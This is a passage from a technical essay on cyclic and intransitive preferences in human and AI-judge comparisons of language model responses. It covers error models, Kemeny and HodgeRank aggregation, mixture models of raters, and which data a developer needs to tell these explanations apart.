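| Llama-4 | triples | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | triples | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | sets of four | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | sets of four | 8.2% | 2.9% |

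The last two error rates are too low to be the judges' real ones. *Voting with the Graph* also tested the model Qwen3-32B, which preferred the response labelled as best in 85.7% of comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. If the other 14.3% of its judgments were independent errors, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. The count excludes ties, which the judge sometimes declared. This hides some cycles, but far too few to explain the difference. Most of the judge's disagreements with the labels must therefore be consistent with each other, as they would be if it always favoured longer answers.

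Ties also make the cycle rate easy to lower without improving the judge. When a different prompt made Qwen3-32B more cautious, its cycle rate fell to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.8%. *TrustJudge* (2025), by contrast, records a violation if a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. Its rates are therefore not comparable with either of the other two counts.

### What repeating the questions reveals

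If errors are independent and each judgment is wrong less than half of the time, errors lower the better item's expected win rate in each pair, but it stays above one half. With enough repetitions, the majority judgments therefore match the true ranking and the cycles disappear.

Errors also weaken real cycles. If one item beats another with probability w without errors, an error rate of e changes that probability to w + e(1 − 2w). At an error rate of 10%, a win rate of two thirds falls to 63%. Such errors cannot make a mixture of rankings violate the triangle inequality, because they only move its win rates towards an even split. So even with independent errors, neither a single ranking nor a mixture of rankings can produce a three-item cycle in which every item beats the next 80% of the time.

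The table compares a rater whose ranking is ABC and who errs in 10% of judgments with one who draws one of Condorcet's three rankings at random for each judgment. It gives each rater's chance of producing a cycle when the majority of their repeated judgments decides each pair.

| Judgments per pair | One ranking, 10% errors | Condorcet's three rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 42.4% |
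| 5 | 0.8% | 50.3% |

If raters judge each pair only once, we cannot tell rater error from multiple rankings by the overall cycle rate. A rate of 9% could mean that raters misjudge each pair 10% of the time, or that Condorcet's rankings apply to 27% of triples and raters judge the rest perfectly. If we instead take the majority of five judgments per pair, cycles would appear in about 1% of triples under the first explanation and about 14% under the second.

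This test assumes that the errors are independent and that the rater's ranking does not drift between repetitions. But some errors recur every time. If an AI judge always picks the response it reads first, and the developer always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the judge will produce the same cycle however often the developer repeats the comparisons.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) guards against this by showing every pair in both orders and keeping a triple only if the judge picks the same winner both times on all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples contained a cycle for any combination of judge and prompt layout, and four of the eight combinations produced none. The filter also lowers the rate by removing triples with close pairs on which the judge wavers. But if a judge drew one of Condorcet's rankings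 at random for each verdict, 52% of the triples that passed the filter would still contain cycles, so evenly balanced disagreement of that kind must have been rare in these judges.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found much more inconsistency when they repeated questions to seven AI models. Each model compared every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes, with four wordings and both orders of each pair. In the dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

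The main test Chawla and colleagues use checks a condition that models can violate without producing a full cycle. Suppose each item has a score, and the model compares two items by adding independent noise to each score and picking the higher. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two wins. The models violated this condition more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order constant.

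The test rules out noise attached to each item, but not errors that depend on the pair. A model with only one ranking might compare similar items reliably and dissimilar ones badly, and so fail the test. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

They also fitted a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually predicted those pairs at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

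On factual questions, a second ranking can be a mistake. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver third, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Population figures give one correct order, so these components describe the model's recurring errors about Denver rather than different points of view. The mixture's better predictions are evidence that the errors follow a pattern, but not that anyone would endorse the rankings.

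### Cycles within one person

Psychologists have mostly tested people's consistency with gambles. Suppose five gambles offer a 50% chance of $100, 54% of $96, 58% of $92, 62% of $88 and 66% of $84. Someone who ignores differences in probability of less than ten percentage points will choose the larger prize between any two neighbours on this list. The first and last gambles differ by 16 points, so the same person chooses the $84 gamble over the $100 one, which completes a cycle.

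*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported consistent and predictable cycles with gambles of this kind. Participants chose between five gambles, two at a time, and saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half of the time. He had selected the participants with a preliminary test, so the result does not show how common such cycles are.

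Montgomery in 1977, Lindman and Lyons in 1978, and Budescu and Weiss in 1987 reported similar results. But Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and concluded that it did not refute transitivity if each participant could have a different ranking. Twenty choices are weak evidence of a preference when a pair is close, because someone indifferent between two gambles still has a 25% chance of picking a given one at least 12 times.

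Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that even a real majority cycle would not show that the person ever held a circular preference. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at the place nearest to where the academic has just taught. She ranks the places by distance every time, but her three starting points produce Condorcet's three rankings, so her choices form a majority cycle.

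They therefore tested whether a mixture of rankings could have produced each person's win rates. They reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, many designed to elicit cycles. They found significant violations only about as often as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce them by chance. Later attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern also failed, and few of the people tested chose as the threshold rule predicts.

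This is good evidence against strong, stable cycles in most people, but it does not distinguish errors from second rankings. A person with one ranking and independent errors also passes the test, as does a person with a circular preference if at least a third of their judgments are errors. Regenwetter and colleagues question explanations based on error alone when they require high error rates. In 1993, Sopher and Gigliotti explained cycles entirely by errors, but had to assume error rates that could exceed 25%.

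Counting cycles is a poor substitute for modelling the errors. *Can LLMs Rank?* describes a long-established measure by Kendall and Smith, who scored a judge's reliability by the number of three-item cycles. But Regenwetter and colleagues show that this count is a weak indicator of the number of mistakes. Suppose a rater orders 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair. That mistake creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 if they are the first and the last.

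The direction of the cycles can also mislead. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, among others, tested whether a predicted cycle was more common than its reverse, but errors alone can produce this imbalance. If all participants rank A first, B second and C third, and make errors in 10% of their comparisons, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A appears nine times as often as its reverse.

A low number of cycles is equally ambiguous. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a random procedure, with no fixed ranking, still give transitive answers about three options fairly often. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons gives transitive answers three quarters of the time.

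A cycle that the same person repeats is much more informative than one they produce once. At an error rate of 10%, someone with the ranking ABC produces some cycle on 9% of attempts, but produces the same cycle twice in a row only 0.7% of the time. Repeated questions also let us estimate the error rate, e. If errors are independent and the ranking stays fixed, the rater changes their answer to a repeated question with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%.

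Large collections of human judgments about text rarely allow this test. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between answers, but more than 95% of them come from a data set built from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In that data set, one comment counts as preferred to another if it has the higher score despite appearing later. Preferences derived from one score per comment cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters thought. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for AI judges, and these rates don't directly measure how consistently people compare AI responses.

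### Cycles made by pooling

Raters who never make a mistake can still produce cycles when a developer pools their judgments. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions described earlier, such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

If three raters draw their rankings uniformly, their majorities on any three responses form a cycle only if the raters hold Condorcet's three rankings or the reverses of those rankings, which happens with probability 1/18. A set of 99 responses contains 33 separate triples. The rankings within one triple are independent of those within another, so the chance that none of the 33 has a cycle is (17/18)³³, or 15%. With 300 responses, the chance falls to 0.3%. For rankings drawn from a Luce model, the theorem needs limits on the weights so that the chance of a cycle in each triple doesn't shrink towards zero.

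A developer must have the same people judge all three pairs to tell disagreement between people from circular preferences within one person. If each person's answers are consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement. If individuals keep repeating a cycle, the cause must be within each person.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, pooled from many people. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense of those two groups, and a third has the remaining 15%. The fit does not show whether about a quarter of people prefer to save doctors and executives, or whether many people sometimes do.

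### Reversing the fewest judgments

A developer who believes that the judgments come from one ranking has to choose which judgments to overrule. The best-known method, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, takes several rankings, counts the pairs on which each one disagrees with a candidate ranking, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that the method is equivalent to taking the majority judgments and reversing the set with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this set a minimum feedback arc set. If there is one judgment per pair, all margins are equal, so the method reverses as few judgments as possible.

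The error model justifies choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If a ranking disagrees with d of N judgments, a rater who holds that ranking would give those judgments with probability e^d(1 − e)^(N − d), where e is the error rate. For any error rate below one half, this probability is highest when d is smallest. At an error rate of 10%, each extra disagreement divides it by nine.

The method cannot single out one ranking for the original mole question. ABC, BCA and CAB each require reversing one judgment, and nothing in the data favours any of them. Choosing ABC means treating C over A as the mistake, when the mistake could just as well be A over B or B over C.

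The fourth response, D, breaks the tie by creating a second cycle. People prefer A and B to D, and D to C, so the new cycle is A over D, D over C, C over A. Only the judgment C over A belongs to both cycles, so no other single reversal can remove both. Reversing it gives the ranking ABDC. If these judgments come from one ranking and errors are equally likely on every pair, C over A is the most likely mistake.

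Adding more items does not always show which judgments are mistakes. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav counted how many rankings tied for requiring the fewest changes to random sets of preferences, which could also have gaps and contradictions. The average rose from 3.9 with three items to 21 with five. One example with seven items had 49 tied rankings.

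The method also cannot correct errors that produce no cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved that, when all reversals are weighted equally, each judgment in a smallest set of reversals is the only reversed judgment in some three-item cycle. The method therefore never reverses a judgment that belongs to no three-item cycle.

Finding the best ranking, known as Kemeny's problem, is hard in general. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard for four input rankings and every larger even number, but left the case of three open. Peters proved in July 2026 that it is also NP-hard for three. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Claude Fable 5 helped simplify it. Adding a ranking and its reverse to the input never changes the best answer, so the problem is also NP-hard for every larger odd number.

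Finding the best single compromise between known rankings is a different problem from deciding whether three rankings can reproduce a pattern. Its difficulty matters little for small sets of responses. For eight responses, a computer can check all 40,320 possible rankings one by one.

### Splitting off the cyclic part

A Hodge decomposition divides the preferences into a part that can be explained by giving each item a score and a part made up of cycles, rather than overruling particular judgments. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye based a ranking method, HodgeRank, on it in 2011.

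The method gives each judgment a strength, such as its margin, and gives the opposite judgment the same strength with a negative sign. It then chooses item scores whose differences fit these strengths with the smallest sum of squared errors. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the strengths. If the data cover every pair equally, an item's score is the sum of its strengths against the other items, divided by the number of items.

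If each judgment on the original mole question has strength 1, each response wins by 1 and loses by 1, so all three score zero and the whole pattern is cyclic. With the fourth response, A and B each win twice and lose once, while C and D each win once and lose twice, so A and B score 1/4 and C and D score −1/4. Kemeny's method ranks A above B and D above C, but both pairs tie under these scores.

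The cyclic part does not directly measure error. In the four-response example, five sixths of the total squared strength is cyclic, even though reversing one of the six judgments would remove every cycle. Even three judgments that fit ABC perfectly have a small cyclic part if they all have strength 1, because scores that put A above B by 1 and B above C by 1 must put A above C by 2.

A Bradley–Terry reward model treats the original cycle in the same way. The three score differences around the cycle add up to zero, so raising one above zero pushes at least one other below zero. This increases the total penalty, because the penalty for a judgment rises faster as its score difference falls. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average penalty is log 2, about 0.69, the same as for guessing.

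When the majorities differ in size, the two approaches can choose different winners. In the earlier population with three groups of unequal size, 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Kemeny's method reverses the weakest of these majorities, C over A, and ranks the responses ABC. Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank put B first, because it wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for A. The reward model would then push the language model towards B, although most people prefer A to B.

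### Choosing between a repair and more rankers

Reversing or removing a few judgments works best when there is one ranking, errors are rare and independent, and there are enough items for cycles to point to the mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* tested a fast approximation to Kemeny's method on simulated judgments of 8 to 12 items. On average, 85% of the judgments it removed were errors, compared with 20% of judgments picked at random. But the simulations assumed a single true ranking, so they cannot show that cycles in real data are errors. The paper warns that the method may discard valid preferences if responses excel in different ways.

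The same paper then used Kemeny's method to train Qwen3-14B on an AI judge's comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the trained model scored 52.9, compared with 52.5 using HodgeRank and 51.6 using plain win rates, which leave the cycles in place. The scores varied by about a point between training runs, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer Kemeny's method to HodgeRank.

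Equal scores are the safer choice when nothing in a cycle indicates which judgment is wrong, because ranking one response best would be arbitrary and training would then favour it. However, a single mistake can change several scores, where Kemeny's method might have isolated it.

Adding rankers is worthwhile if the cycle persists with more independent judgments and the extra rankings improve predictions for pairs not used in fitting. The decision also depends on what is being judged. When people disagree about whether kindness or accuracy is more important, averaging their rankings loses information about what they want. A second ranking may also help predict the answers of an AI judge that is confused about the size of Denver, but a developer should correct that mistake instead of training on it.

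## From raters to rankings: what the data can identify

Two populations can have identical win rates without sharing a single ranking. Suppose half of one population ranks three options ABC and half ranks them CBA, while the other population splits evenly between ACB and BCA. Each population contains a ranking and its reverse in equal numbers, so both split evenly on every pair. If each rater judges only one pair, no amount of data can show which population the raters belong to.

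Two judgments from each rater can settle it. Suppose every rater compares A with B and B with C. The table shows the share of raters who would give each combination of answers. The last column is for raters who toss a coin for every judgment, which also produces even splits.

| Answers | Half ABC, half CBA | Half ACB, half BCA | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 50% | 0% | 25% |
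| A over B, C over B | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B over A, B over C | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| B over A, C over B | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Errors reduce the contrast but do not remove it. If raters get 10% of judgments wrong, 41% of raters in the ABC/CBA population say "A over B, B over C", compared with 9% in the ACB/BCA population.

Whether the data can separate the two populations depends on which pairs people compare. Comparing A with B and A with C would not separate them, because in both populations half of the people put A first and half put A last.

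With three items, pairs of judgments reveal the share of every ranking, provided that raters are consistent and make no errors. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must hold ABC, so the share of raters who give both answers is the share who hold that ranking. Win rates reveal only how much more common a ranking is than its reverse:

share of ABC − share of CBA = P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Suppose that, among the responses to the mole question, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Then ABC must be 20 percentage points more common than CBA, as must BCA than ACB and CAB than BAC. Each of Condorcet's three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) could therefore have any share from 20% to 40%.

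Populations with more rankings can require more judgments per rater. Mao and Wu (2020) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 judgments per rater, where log₂ k is rounded down, are always enough to identify k rankings and their shares, but fewer are not always enough. Two or three rankings therefore take two judgments per rater, and four to seven take three. The theorem assumes that raters make no errors and that the developer knows exactly how often each combination of answers occurs.

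The logarithm comes from repeated halving. Any pair on which the k rankings disagree splits them into two groups, the smaller of which has at most k/2 rankings. Splitting the smaller group again in the same way isolates one ranking after at most log₂ k pairs. Adding any other pair to these questions shows how that ranking orders it, so the developer can reconstruct the whole ranking, subtract its share from the totals and repeat the process with the rest.

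Asking each rater to compare a few well-chosen pairs can reveal more than asking for a ranking of three responses. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes two populations, one split equally between the rankings ABCD and BADC, the other between ABDC and BACD. Both produce the same rankings of any three responses, in the same proportions. But if each rater compares A with B and C with D, half of the first population prefers A to B and C to D, while nobody in the second does.

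### When different groups judge different pairs

A developer can create a unanimous cycle by giving each pair to a different group of raters. Suppose doctors rank the responses to the mole question by accuracy (ABC), office workers by brevity (BCA) and patients by kindness (CAB). The table shows two ways of dividing the work.

| Pair | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Doctors: A | Office workers: B |
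| B or C? | Office workers: B | Patients: C |
| C or A? | Patients: C | Doctors: A |

Every win rate is 100% under both divisions, but the cycles run in opposite directions. Nobody made an error or changed their mind.

The win rates around each cycle add up to 3, which violates the triangle inequality. Such a violation is evidence against a mixture of rankings only if similar people judged every pair. Much milder imbalances in who judges each pair can also violate the inequality. In Condorcet's arrangement, the win rates exceed two thirds whenever the one group that disagrees with each step makes up less than a third of that pair's raters.

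Assigning pairs to raters at random prevents the problem. Methods for finding groups of raters usually assume something similar. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that every type of rater is equally likely to receive a given prompt. Recording which rater judged which pair does not correct for a bad assignment if no rater judged more than one of the three pairs.

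### What repeated answers add

A win rate of 70% for A over B has at least three explanations:

- everyone picks A 70% of the time;
- 70% of people always pick A, and 30% always pick B;
- 40% of people always pick A, and the other 60% cannot decide and toss a coin.

Asking the same raters again distinguishes these cases. On average, raters would change their answer 42% of the time in the first case, never in the second and 30% of the time in the third.

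Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general measure. They take how often two different raters disagree about a pair and subtract how often one rater, asked twice about the same pair, gives different answers. The difference is half of what they call persistent disagreement, which is the variance between raters in their average answer (counting A as 1 and B as −1). They prove that anonymous forced choices cannot identify this quantity unless the raters are unanimous.

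Asking raters the same question repeatedly does not show how many are undecided, because a rater with no preference and one whose preference changes often give similar answers. Letting raters abstain does show this. The analysis treats repeated answers as independent, so a rater who remembers and repeats an earlier answer would appear to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on data simulated from their own model, which checks the mathematics but not whether raters behave as the model assumes.

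Asking each rater about the same pair repeatedly also cannot distinguish the ABC/CBA population from the ACB/BCA population, because every rater in both gives the same answer each time. Telling the populations apart requires judgments by the same rater on different pairs.

### How strongly each type of person feels

Anonymous judgments also hide the strength of people's preferences. Suppose everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone scores A higher than B by 0.41, A wins 60% of the time. A also wins 60% of the time if 82% of people score A higher by 1 and 18% score B higher by 10, but then B has the higher average score.

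*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. The paper divides people into user types, each with its own reward function. If there are at least two types, no number of anonymous judgments can reliably show which response has the higher average reward.

Two judgments by the same person help show how much scores vary between people. In the example, a rater asked twice picks A both times with a probability of 36% if everyone has the same scores, but 44% if 18% of people strongly prefer B. Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate the variation and approximately correct the training of a language model for it.

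If one person of each type judges every pair, and the types are equally common, the pairs on which all types agree give the average score difference exactly. Suppose one type scores A higher by 2 and the other scores B higher by 1. Both pick A with probability 23.7%, and both pick B with probability 8.7%. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹, where the exponent is the sum of the two score differences, 2 − 1 = 1. Halving that sum gives the average, 0.5 in favor of A.

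Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of rater, any method in a broad class that trains the language model directly and finds the right average must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, which wastes a lot of data. Fitting a separate reward model for each type avoids this waste but takes more compute and storage.

They also tested the method on existing comparisons of chatbot responses, relabelled by three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on labels that all three types agreed on matched their average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on anonymous labels. To get the agreed labels, they resampled the simulated answers to each pair until all three types gave the same one, which would be much harder with real people.

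### Fitting groups to tracked raters

Analysts usually allow for errors by fitting several groups, each with its own model of how members judge. Three models are common:

- The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score in each group, as described earlier for a single reward model.
- The Plackett–Luce model is the Luce model described earlier, which fills rankings from the top. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking ABC has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.
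- The Mallows model gives each group a central ranking. The probability of any other ranking shrinks by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each pair on which it disagrees with the central one. With three items and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has a probability of 38% and its reverse 5%.

Nobody knows in advance which rater belongs to which group. The expectation–maximization algorithm estimates the groups and their members together:

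1. Guess each group's share of the population and its scores.
2. For each rater, multiply each group's share by the probability that a member would give all of that rater's judgments. Divide each product by their total to get the rater's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities over all raters.
4. Refit each group's scores, weighting every judgment by the probability that its rater belongs to the group.
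5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose two groups currently have equal shares. Members of group 1 have an 80% chance of preferring A to B and a 70% chance of preferring B to C. For group 2, the chances are 40% and 20%. A rater who picks A over B has a 67% chance of belonging to group 1. If the rater also picks B over C, that chance rises to 87.5%. The rater's judgments then get a weight of 0.875 in refitting group 1 and 0.125 in refitting group 2.

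The result can depend on the initial guess. Groups that start out identical receive identical updates and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough clustering of the raters. Their version of the algorithm fits a language model, rather than a table of scores, to each group, so it can handle responses that no rater has seen.

One test compared several fitted models with a single model for everyone, using 1,500 simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each with 32 judgments based on opinion polls. The best of the fitted models predicted preferences more accurately than the single model for Britain and Pakistan, by 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points, but less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico, by 1.7 and 0.7 points. In all four countries, the fitted models favoured the chosen responses more strongly than the single model did.

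### When only one set of groups fits

An algorithm always returns some groups, even if others fit the data equally well. A model is *identifiable* if knowing its probabilities exactly would be enough to determine the groups.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that even anonymous pairwise judgments can identify two Bradley–Terry groups, for almost all scores and group shares, when there are at least five items. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns: three score differences in each group and one group's share. With five items, there are ten win rates and nine unknowns.

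The exceptions include two groups of equal size with opposite scores, which split evenly on every pair. The result also requires exact win rates and groups that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Both requirements are demanding, because the groups can be detected only from the precise win rates.

Full rankings do not always identify noisy groups either, because members of different groups can give the same ranking. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that k Plackett–Luce groups are not identifiable for every parameter value with 2k − 1 or fewer items, so two groups need at least four items and three need at least six. But for almost all parameter values, rankings of eight items identify up to six groups, and rankings of ten identify up to 24.

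Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues' condition requires at least eight candidates for four groups. Different blocs might therefore explain the same votes equally well, although the paper does not show that they do.

Mallows groups that share the same known φ are always identifiable from full rankings, but finding them can take a lot of data. Mao and Wu showed that when φ is close to 1, halving its distance from 1 multiplies the number of rankings needed by about 4 for one group, 16 for two or three groups, and 64 for four to seven. Their result applies to equal-sized groups and a fixed number of items.

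Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small language model and simulated groups. When the model learned from pairwise comparisons, it did no better than chance at assigning rankings to three or four groups. It recovered the groups when it learned from longer rankings.

To compensate for short rankings, they have a language model write extra responses, which they place below the ones that raters ranked. They report that this, together with Plackett–Luce groups, improves clustering accuracy over simpler models. However, their identifiability proof assumes that the probability of every possible selection of responses in the top places is known. The training data lack this information because the extra responses always go last. Any improvement must therefore come partly from the assumption that the extra responses are worse, rather than from the raters' rankings.

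### Choosing the best of three responses

Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can reveal more than asking them to pick the better of two. When asked for the best of A, B and C, raters never pick B in the ABC/CBA population and never pick C in the ACB/BCA population.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply this to people who score responses by known features, such as relevance and style, but weight them differently. If half the people share one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, they split evenly on every pair of responses, just as they would if nobody cared about any feature. Suppose three responses differ only in length. Half the people give the longest a score of 2, the middle one 0 and the shortest −2, while the other half do the reverse. Asked to choose among all three, only 12% would pick the middle response, compared with a third if nobody cared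 about length.

A 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues shows that one choice per person from at least three responses can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires infinitely many people and responses whose features vary enough. People's weights must also be independent of the responses they see, and extreme weights must not be too common.

Fox's theorem is consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that three items are too few for two groups. They consider one fixed set of items, with separate scores for each. In Fox's theorem, responses can vary from person to person, but each person's weights on the features stay the same, so choices from many different sets provide evidence about the same weights.

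Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters, who had one of three personalities and chose between descriptions of behaviour. Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite preferences, and each rater made only one choice. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its preferences.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
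| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Fitted groups, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Fitted groups, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposing personalities, but the models were still far less accurate than those trained with known personalities. Identifiability describes what unlimited data could reveal, and a real data set can reveal much less.

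### Choosing the number of groups

Analysts often fit models with one, two, and then three groups of raters, and compare how well each predicts judgments left out of the fitting. The best test uses some of a rater's judgments to infer their group and then predicts the rest. With only one judgment per rater, analysts can check the predicted win rates but not whether the model has put raters in the right groups.

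Another common method, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes each extra parameter. With ten items, another Bradley–Terry group adds ten parameters (nine scores and one share). If there are 1,000 raters, the extra group must raise the logarithm of the data's probability by about 35 to improve the criterion.

The number of groups that predicts best may differ from the true number. Chidambaram and colleagues settled on four groups for both of their data sets, although they had built one of them from only three personalities. Accuracy showed no clear trend as they added groups. They picked four based on how strongly the models favoured the chosen responses, which peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that.

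The number of groups also differs from the majority dimension, which depends only on the winner of each pair. If 60% of people rank the options ABC and 40% rank them CBA, there are two groups, but the majority dimension is one because the majority on every pair agrees with ABC.

The majority dimension can also be larger than the number of groups. Suppose 40% of people always follow the ranking CAB. The other 60% follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C, so they usually agree with the ranking BAC. Across the whole population, A beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, and C beats A 56% of the time. The majorities form a cycle, so reproducing them takes three rankings.

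### One rater with several rankings, and many raters with one

Fitted groups of raters can share the same ranking. Suppose every rater ranks the items ABC, but half make errors in 2% of their judgments and the other half in 30%. With enough judgments per rater, two groups fit better than one. Different raters would disagree about a pair 27% of the time, while the same rater would give two different answers 23% of the time. The measure proposed by Saravanan and colleagues would therefore show persistent disagreement, although the raters differ only in their error rates. Comparing the order of the items in each fitted group guards against mistaking this difference for a difference in ranking.

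One rater can also behave like several rankers. If a person picks ABC or CBA at random for each judgment, their answers are indistinguishable from coin tosses. If the person instead picks one ranking at the start of a session and keeps to it, two judgments from that session look as if they came from a population divided between ABC and CBA. Repeating the questions in a later session would distinguish this person, who would change their answers half the time, from people with fixed rankings, who never would.

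Fitting methods differ in whether they allow for such a rater. Chidambaram and colleagues give each rater one set of membership probabilities for all their judgments. Li and colleagues assign each ranking to a group separately, so the same person can belong to different groups on different prompts. This is more flexible, but it loses the evidence from linking a person's judgments.

### What a data set must record

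The table lists what developers need to record to tell these explanations apart.

| Information | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| A stable code for each rater | Disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person |
| Judgments by the same rater on several pairs of the same items | Populations with the same win rates but different rankings |
| Repeats of the same pair, some in later sessions | Lasting disagreement from errors and changes of mind |
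| Abstentions | People with no preference from people with opposing ones |
| How raters were assigned to pairs | Real cycles from cycles caused by the assignment |

If a prompt has ten responses and a rater judges five of the 45 pairs at random, the chance that they judge all three pairs among some set of three responses is only about 8%. Deliberately assigning a rater all three pairs takes three judgments. If a prompt has only two responses, no rater can provide this evidence, and any groups must be inferred from patterns across different prompts.

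The data in recent research often do not link preferences to the people who hold them. Most of the human preferences that Jahan and colleagues assembled come from vote totals, which do not show who preferred what. UltraFeedback, one of the data sets that Li and colleagues use, has rankings by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so the groups they fit to it represent criteria rather than people.

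Chidambaram and colleagues simulate raters from poll data that give only the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They draw each rater's answers independently from these percentages, so two simulated Mexicans differ only by chance. Real Mexicans might also disagree consistently about religion and politics, so finding groups among real people is much harder than recovering the four countries from the simulated data.

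## Raters whose preferences change

A rater's judgments can form a cycle even if the rater holds a consistent ranking at every moment, because that ranking can change. Suppose a rater holds the ranking ABC in the first week of the mole study and picks A over B and B over C. By the second week, the rater cares more about kindness, holds the ranking CAB, and picks C over A. The three judgments form a cycle, although each fits the ranking the rater held at the time.

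Two rankings are enough here because only one ranking decides each pair, whereas majority rule needs three. An explanation that allows unlimited changes fits any pattern of judgments, as does the rule that one supporting ranking is enough. If the judgments are dated, an explanation that limits the number of changes can be tested. If the rater changed only once, neither the judgments before the change nor those after it can contain a cycle. A rater who completes a cycle among A, B and C and then another among D, E and F must have changed at least twice.

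Suppose the rater's ranking rotates weekly through ABC, BCA and CAB, and the developer asks about all three pairs every week. In the pooled answers, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. These are the same rates as in Condorcet's table, with weeks in place of people.

The timing of the questions can distort these figures, just as giving each pair to a different group of raters can. If the developer asks about each pair in a different week, the answers may all follow the cycle or all go against it, depending on the order of the pairs.

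### Telling change from error

One answer per pair cannot show why a rater's judgments form a cycle. The rater may have changed their preferences, pressed the wrong button, or used a different criterion each time. Repeating the questions helps, because every ranking that puts C above A disagrees with the ranking ABC on at least one other pair. A rater whose ranking has changed from ABC to one with C above A will therefore also change their answer on A and B, on B and C, or on both. If C over A was a slip, the rater will probably pick A next time and repeat their other answers.

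The table gives the chance that a rater contradicts a first-week answer when the developer repeats a randomly chosen pair.

| Rater | Same session | One week later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds ABC, with 10% errors | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Draws one of Condorcet's rankings at random for each answer | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Moves from ABC to CAB after the first week | 0% | 67% | 67% |
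| Rotates weekly through ABC, BCA and CAB | 0% | 67% | 0% |

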